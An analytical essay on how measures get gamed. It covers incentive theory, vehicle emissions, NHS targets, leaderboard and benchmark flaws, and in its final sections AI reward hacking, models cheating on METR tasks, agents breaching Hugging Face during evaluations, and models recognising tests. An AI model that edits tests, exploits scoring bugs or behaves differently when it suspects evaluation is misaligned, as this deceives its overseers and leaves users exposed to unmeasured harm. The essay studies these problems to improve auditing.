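*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A measure is distorted if it pulls effort towards the wrong things, and risky if the result depends on luck. A checklist of safety documents carries little risk, because a company knows exactly how to pass, but it is badly distorted if the company can write the documents without doing the safety work. An attack by skilled testers is less distorted but riskier, because the result depends more on what they happen to try. An auditor can reduce the risk by averaging several tests, but this does not reduce distortion,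 since a developer that trained on the test questions will do well every time.

### What the measure leaves out

Developers can also do harm by improving what the auditor measures. For example, a developer could reduce dangerous answers by having staff read every conversation. The assistant's failure rate would really fall, but its users would lose their privacy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem by modelling a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Because attention and screen space are scarce, the model limits the sum of the squares of the four values to 100.

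Suppose the website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal works well at first. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Once all four values reach 5, each further gain in revenue removes more value elsewhere than it adds, but the measured total keeps rising. A regulator who stopped watching halfway would think the metric had succeeded.

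Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed goal that leaves out even one attribute eventually makes things worse than any given level. The robot must keep pushing the measured goal towards its limit. The attributes must compete for something scarce, so that endless gains in one require endless losses in another. People must also care about balance, for instance because each further gain matters less to them. Finally, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause this harm. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, so the true total ends only slightly below where it started.

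These conditions describe a system that nobody corrects. A regulator who can change the metric or withdraw the product could step in if someone notices the losses before they become extreme.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a guarantee that a higher proxy score will never mean a worse result. They call a proxy P hackable with respect to a true goal T if there are two ways of behaving, x and y, such that:

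P(x) > P(y) but T(x) < T(y)

For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the robot's score counts only the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, so the score is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms.

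This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, with a probability of 60%, it scores 0.6 and cleans 0.6 rooms on average. If it instead cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 and cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The first behaviour gets the higher score even though it cleans fewer rooms.

A proxy is unhackable if raising its score never makes the system do worse on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every behaviour exactly as the true goal does and useless ones that give every behaviour the same score. The result still holds if the system is limited to behaviours that score close to the maximum. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a total score that adds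 up rewards for individual actions.

If the system has only a finite list of possible behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although it may be hard to find. A regulator that approved just three settings for a safety filter could compare every pair and check that the proxy never scored the more dangerous one higher, but it could not do this for every way of training the model behind the filter.

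This is a very strict test, and a hackable proxy may never cause any trouble. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that its score would not count that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a later, more practical definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a proxy that tracks the true goal under some existing behaviour, and counts the proxy as hackable only if maximising it leads to a worse result than that behaviour. A regulator applying this definition would ask whether the target would leave the public worse off than having no target.

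### Why an imperfect measure can still help

These results don't mean that overseers should stop measuring. Picking the best of 100 candidates by an error-prone score gives a true value of 1.77, far better than picking at random. The website improves from 16 to 20 before it gets worse. Even the developer that puts 90% of its spending into gaming does more real work than it would with no reward, unless it would do no real work without a reward and gaming crowds out all real work with one.

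How quickly a measure loses its value depends on how hard people try to improve it, how easily they can game it and how much it leaves out. A company that checks its failure rate once a month to find faults is under much less pressure to lower that rate than one whose licence depends on it. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

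### Remedies and their costs

An overseer can weaken the reward. Suppose each unit of real work is worth 1 to the public, gaming is worth nothing, and the two do not compete for time. With a reward of b, the net benefit after subtracting the costs of both is b − b²(1 + k)/2, which is highest when b = 1/(1 + k). If k = 9, the best reward is 0.1, which produces a net gain of 0.05, while a reward of 1 would produce a net loss of 4. But lowering the reward from 1 to 0.1 also cuts real work from 1 to 0.1.

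This is a major drawback if the work prevents serious harm. If each unit of real work is worth 10 to the public, the best reward goes back up to 1, and the gaming is worth tolerating. A regulator can also use a score to decide which companies to inspect, rather than which ones pass. This gives companies less reason to game the score, but the regulator needs enough inspectors to carry out the inspections.

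Broader measures are harder to game. An auditor could check privacy and usefulness as well as dangerous answers, although each extra test costs money and may fail a safe system by chance. Adding measures can also backfire if they reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an idealised case in which a small reward for an intermediate step leads an agent to stay there forever, despite a large reward for reaching the goal. Similarly, if a regulator gave a little credit for every safety test a developer ran and a lot for fixing faults, the developer might keep running tests and fix few faults.

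When nobody can measure an important task, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving it to different people from those who do the measurable work. A developer could pay one team partly by test results and give another a fixed salary to investigate incidents. The testers would then have no incident work to neglect. But the developer would need more staff, and only the investigators' own motivation and their manager's judgement would keep them working hard.

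Secret tests make gaming harder. In the example where engineers do both kinds of work, if secret requests reduced k from 9 to 1, real work would rise from 0.11 to 0.91. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a secret test is fair, and the auditor has to keep replacing requests that leak. The sensible compromise is to publish the standard and the pass mark but keep the requests secret until after the test.

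Random tests discourage developers from preparing only for the tests they expect. Suppose an assistant has to be safe in ten languages, and the auditor picks one at random to test after the developer submits the assistant. The developer can no longer work only on English. But a developer that has made nine languages safe still has a 10% chance of failing, and one that has made only five safe has a 50% chance of passing. Testing more languages would be fairer but would cost more.

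Overseers can also limit how hard anyone optimises, giving up some quality in return for protection against large errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces this remedy through several earlier papers. For example, the overseer could choose at random from the ten best of 100 candidates instead of taking the top one. With ordinary errors, this lowers the average true value of the choice from 1.77 to about 1.2, but with the scoring bug it raises the average from about 0.8 to 1.1, because an affected candidate no longer wins automatically.

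When developers train a model to score well, they often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not be enough if errors in the score have heavy tails. A model could behave almost as before but, once in a million answers, wrongly score a billion points. Its average score would rise by 1,000, but the penalty could still be tiny. A cap on the score would prevent this, but the developer could not tell a good answer from an excellent one if both were above the cap.

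Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other limits. The system could leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged, but then someone has to know what those attributes are, which is the original difficulty. The overseer could also keep updating the goal to cover whatever people currently care about most. In the website example, the overseer would stop the system once all four values reached 5. Their proof that updating helps assumes that the system changes slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't waste resources or resist the change. If the system might destroy a large amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in the score, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

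A simpler limit for the developer with 20 versions of its assistant would be to require it to choose one version before the official test and allow it only one attempt. Its chance of a perfect result would then fall from about 95% to 14%. The developer could still run its own tests beforehand, but lucky results in those would not count. An honest developer with an unlucky result would have to wait for another attempt, so the regulator would need to decide how long to keep a possibly safe product off the market.

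## How organisations raise a score without improving what it measures

Making a developer choose one version of its assistant before the official test stops it from submitting the luckiest of 20, but it can still inflate its score in other ways. It can prepare for the test, for example by training the assistant to refuse the kinds of request the auditor used last year. It can submit a stricter version than the one its customers use, or run several tests and publish only the best result. It can also behave differently during the inspection, perhaps by having extra staff watch for dangerous answers that week.

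A score can be inflated without anyone lying. A developer that takes every advantage the rules allow is optimising for the test, which may be legal. It is deceiving the auditor if it encourages a belief it knows is false, such as that customers use the stricter version of the system. Sometimes the test itself is faulty and nobody has gamed it. A regulator should punish deception, but fining a company for following badly written rules would be unfair and would not fix the rules.

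### Fuel consumption on the road

EU law limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. The official figures come from a laboratory test, and buyers also use them to estimate what they will spend on fuel. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, compares these figures with emissions on the road. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the test. By 2016 the gap was about 37%, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used nearly 7 on the road. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*, official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, but the growing gap cancelled out about two-thirds of the improvement.

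Much of this was probably legal optimisation. *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) estimates that flexibility in the test procedure explained more than half of the gap. For example, a manufacturer could start the test with a full battery, so that the engine wasted no fuel on charging it. About a tenth of the gap came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car stands still. These save fuel in everyday driving, but they saved more in the test.

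The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. Among cars registered in 2018, the gap was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to the ICCT. The gap then began to grow again. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission models, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their on-road emissions fell by only 1%.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, have by far the largest gap between official and real-world emissions. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official figure, mainly because the test greatly overestimates how much people drive on electricity. Manufacturers could therefore get closer to their emissions targets without cheating, simply by selling more plug-in hybrids.

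In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road the controls did less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, than the law allowed. carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* notes that the ICCT helped to uncover the fraud. Researchers found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. A more realistic laboratory test might not have exposed them, because Volkswagen could have written software to recognise that test too.

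### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the government began publishing star ratings for hospitals and other health services in England. It based them on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of badly rated services risked losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

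Some services gamed the targets. Ambulance crews were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" slower times to under eight minutes. The response times recorded by such services spiked at eight minutes, much as pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

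One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Wrong figures were much more common than proven dishonesty. The Audit Commission, a public audit body, made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Some hospitals used computer systems that predated the targets and did not record waiting times reliably.

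Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was genuine. The share of emergency patients who said they had waited less than four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may have misjudged their waits, but they probably did so in both surveys.

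In a passage quoted by LSE, the university where Bevan worked, the journalist Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that the targets succeeded and wrote that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". *Space, place and (waiting) time* gives a less favourable account, citing research showing that hospitals treated few extra patients overall and met the targets by treating those who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. The targets probably shortened the longest waits, but the ratings did not count the harm to patients who lost their place to someone less ill.

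Early success is also weak evidence that a target will keep working. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals there became better at gaming a similar target the longer it was in place.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

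In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

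Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could contribute to a score. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Their simulations are less helpful because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

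LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. The arithmetic supports that last point, since 10 points gained by luck over a model's first 3,000 votes would shrink to about 1 point after another 27,000. But customers and journalists may have seen the higher score by then.

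The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena promised a partial remedy. If a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will mark the published score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

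Collecting new votes corrects for a lucky score, but it doesn't reveal whether the version Arena voters prefer is the one customers get. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. The version people could download ranked far lower when the Arena added it.

Developers can also use data from the Arena to prepare their models for it, because they receive the requests users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

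LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result is not reliable evidence of how people would vote. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the Arena itself. But Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results closely track Arena scores, so the training probably helps there at least a little.

### Faulty and leaked coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from public software projects. A model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, and developers widely used it to advertise new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended that they stop.

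OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 problems | 731 public problems |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
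| Reviewers | At least six software engineers for each problem | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers for each problem |
| Problems judged faulty | 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher; 249 by the engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which were ones a model had struggled with, and not to all of SWE-bench Verified. A common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function, so a programmer could repair the code correctly and still fail.

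Other reviewers have found faults in both sets. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI labels the older set "Flawed". An outsider audited the whole newer set in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and judged 15% to 24% of its problems unsolvable.

The older set was also contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers were included in models' training data. This can happen unintentionally because developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems.

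A model that has seen the answer may remember a detail the problem description left out. In one case the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered this setting from the software's release notes. The model solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 because of what it had seen in training, contamination added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI did not measure the total effect of contamination, but an effect of this size could account for most of the apparent progress.

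High scores on SWE-bench Pro are suspicious too. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which means the top model passed about 587 problems. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, only 531 problems were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. Some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models gamed it themselves by copying solutions from the projects' records.

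All of these faults can occur even when the developer is honest. But a company misleads its customers if it knows its model was trained on the test's answers and still advertises the score as evidence of skill.

### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Managers can also lose sight of the goal without trying to game the measure. Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it stands for. For example, a manager who has to keep customers happy may come to equate a high survey score with happy customers.

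The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term "surrogation", found that it was worse when managers' pay depended on a measure. Using several measures instead of one reduced this effect. A later study found that surrogation could occur even when the measure did not affect managers' pay, so a company cannot prevent it just by cancelling bonuses.

An AI developer's safety team might review its assistant's failure rate on a test every week. If the rate falls from 2 to 1 in 1,000 over a year, the team may sincerely tell an auditor that the assistant is twice as safe, even though users have started sending kinds of requests that the test does not cover. The auditor could ask what the failure rate leaves out, and it would be a bad sign if nobody on the team could answer.

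Surrogation can also lead to fraud. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many of its products each customer had. Managers pushed staff to sell more, and staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

### Private tests and registration

After its audits, OpenAI called for more tests that experts write privately, so that models cannot learn the answers from the internet. Such a test stays secret only until the auditor first runs it, because the questions then pass through the developer's servers. The auditor could require the developer not to store or train on the questions, but also replacing some of them regularly would be safer.

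Suppose the auditor replaces 1,000 of its 3,000 dangerous requests each year. The developer has trained the assistant on the other 2,000, and it refuses all of those but answers three of the new ones. Its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 overall but 3 in 1,000 on the new requests. If the old and new requests were equally hard for the assistant, there would be only a 1 in 27 chance that all three failures came from the new ones. The auditor should therefore report the two rates separately. Replacing requests makes it harder to compare one year with the next, though, since the new ones may be easier or harder than those they replace.

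Private tests also prevent outsiders from repeating the work. The outsider who audited SWE-bench Pro could do so only because its problems were public. A faulty question in a private test could distort scores for years without outsiders noticing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. A second independent team could inspect the questions before the auditor uses them. If outsiders see the questions only after the test, they will find some faults too late to affect decisions based on the score.

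Registration makes it harder to hide bad results. Drug companies could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, so since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. Similarly, Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions each developer can test privately at once, for example to three. An auditor could let developers keep results confidential until they release a product, so that they are not afraid to test early versions. Registration works best with a private test, because a developer that has a copy of the test can try as many versions as it likes on its own and register only the winner.

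### Checking scores against real use

Bevan and Hood recommend random visits and proper audits of the data behind a score. Both would help against an organisation that prepares for inspections or alters its records. Measuring performance continuously makes it even harder to fake.

Since 2021, new cars in Europe have had to carry fuel meters, and the European Commission compares the readings with the official figures. National authorities also have to test cars already on the road. Díaz and colleagues want the EU to give manufacturers stricter targets if the gap between real and official fuel use grows, which would remove much of the benefit of gaming the laboratory test. In the United States, independent testers have long checked cars on the road, and the gap has grown much less there, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), though other differences between the two markets may also have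 contributed.

For the AI assistant, an auditor could compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. If the assistant answered 0.5 in 1,000 dangerous requests in the test and 2 in 1,000 in use, the auditor would know not to rely on the test score, even without knowing why the rates differed. This is harder than reading a fuel meter because the developer holds the conversations, users have a right to privacy, and someone has to pick out the dangerous requests and judge the answers.

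Reports of actual harm would add useful evidence, but they are easy to misread because a company that looks hard for incidents will find more of them than one that does not look. If a regulator punished whichever company reported the most incidents, every company would have a reason to stop looking. The regulator should therefore check how each company searches for incidents as well as how many it reports.

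## How trained models exploit the measures used to judge them

A developer that never games a test can still get a misleading score, because training can produce a model that games it. In what researchers call reward hacking, a trained model scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what its developer intended.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, training reinforces an attempt that passes through a bug in the scoring program just as it would a correct solution.

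Suppose a developer trains a coding model on hard tasks. In 99% of its attempts the model writes an honest solution, which passes the tests 30% of the time. In the other 1% it edits the tests so that they always pass. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. A shortcut is 3.3 times as likely to pass as an honest attempt, so the odds of a shortcut rise by that factor every round:

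| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% |

The pass rate triples, but the model is no better at writing code. If honest solutions had passed 90% of the time, shortcuts would make up only about 2% of attempts after six rounds. A developer should therefore look for shortcuts first on the tasks that are hardest for its model.

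A model can learn to exploit a measure without wanting a high score or having any notion that a score exists, because the training software selects for behavior that scores well. Some recent models do reason about how a test will score them, and training can reinforce that reasoning too, since it sometimes raises the score.

### When the true score falls

No program can check whether advice is wise or a summary is clear. For such tasks, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the main model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and optimising too hard for its score makes the answers worse. People had often seen this but rarely measured it, because human ratings are expensive.

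In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models, nearly all of them much smaller. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

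As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score was still rising. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how much the chosen answers differ from those the model would ordinarily give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has disappeared.

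Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal failure, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from.

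The gold model also simplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good and the experiment could not capture that. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

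Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a proxy can be optimised before real improvement stops. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the amount of optimisation or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. A developer that keeps optimising without collecting far more data will soon stop getting real improvement.

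The rule fitted the results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments well, across 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy. They also cite studies in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation, though one concludes in its title that this does not eliminate reward hacking.

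An auditor should give little weight to a score the developer used in training, and ask for results on a measure the developer did not use in training. The models that Gao and colleagues studied were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and they expected that their formulas might fail once models could do so.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026 some models were finding ways around their tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

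GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
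|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle estimate is so uncertain because dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest counts every task on which the model cheated as one it could not do. It also depends on METR having caught the cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

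Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the auditor drops those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without the chance to cheat, it might have scored anything from 30% to 70%. If the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks, dropping the four leaves a set that is too easy.

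Anthropic narrowed this kind of uncertainty by rerunning some problems. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety and performance report published with the model), Anthropic lowered a web research score from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 more cases where the model had reached its answer in an unintended way. With the leaks removed, the model still solved eight of the 11 problems, so treating all 11 as failures would have understated its ability.

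An auditor who must publish one number should choose the counting rule before the test, based on the decision the number will inform. A customer wants to know how often the model does the job properly, so cheating should count as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should not be reassured by a low score under that rule. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but it may have been capable of honest work on some of the tasks where it cheated. If there is time, the auditor should rerun those tasks with the loophole closed. Otherwise, the report should give the range of scores and the cheating rate beside the headline number.

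METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is reasonable, though it relies partly on figures from the company under review. METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

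A test can cause harm beyond a wrong score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the July break-in at Hugging Face began during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. The agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Auditors who run such tests should therefore plan for the risks of the test as well as those of the model.

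### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Test requests can be recognizable because they describe an implausible situation or offer an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated how this awareness develops by comparing successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from one stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Each version took alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The share of samples in which the model identified an alignment test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

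In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examines a broader habit it calls metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased on both alignment and ability tests. It also rose in tests where the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

Incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would stop its release, and this reasoning increased over the course of training. There was no such increase when they said that a low score would stop its release.

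System cards published in 2026 report evaluation awareness in several newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always put into words.

Researchers can look for this silent awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. A breakdown by individual turn shows how much a reader of the text alone would miss:

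| Evidence of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Leaving out the ambiguous turns, 7.6% showed awareness, and in about six out of seven of those the model wrote nothing about it.

OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, raises the same problem. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra mentioned evaluation much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra early, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer.

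### What awareness does to a result

A model that recognises a test may behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic found that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found that awareness influenced how often o3 misbehaved, but metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. A model can also guess wrongly what the test rewards. It might recognise an alignment test, conclude that obedience will score well, and follow a dangerous instruction it should have refused.

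A model's ability to recognise tests still makes audit results a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use. Suppose the hypothetical assistant answers 0.5 in 1,000 dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 5 in 1,000 when it does not. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's requests, the auditor measures a rate of 0.95 in 1,000, and the developer's claim appears to be true. But if the assistant almost never mistakes a real request for a test, its users receive about 500 dangerous answers a day, five times the claimed limit. An assistant that behaved the same way everywhere could produce the same audit result and give users fewer than 100 dangerous answers a day.

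Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise a test during training without anyone intending it. An auditor therefore cannot rule out the problem by showing that the developer is honest.

### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. An unsigned Longterm Wiki summary, which needs caution, reports that models were far less aware of being tested when OpenAI built the tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol.

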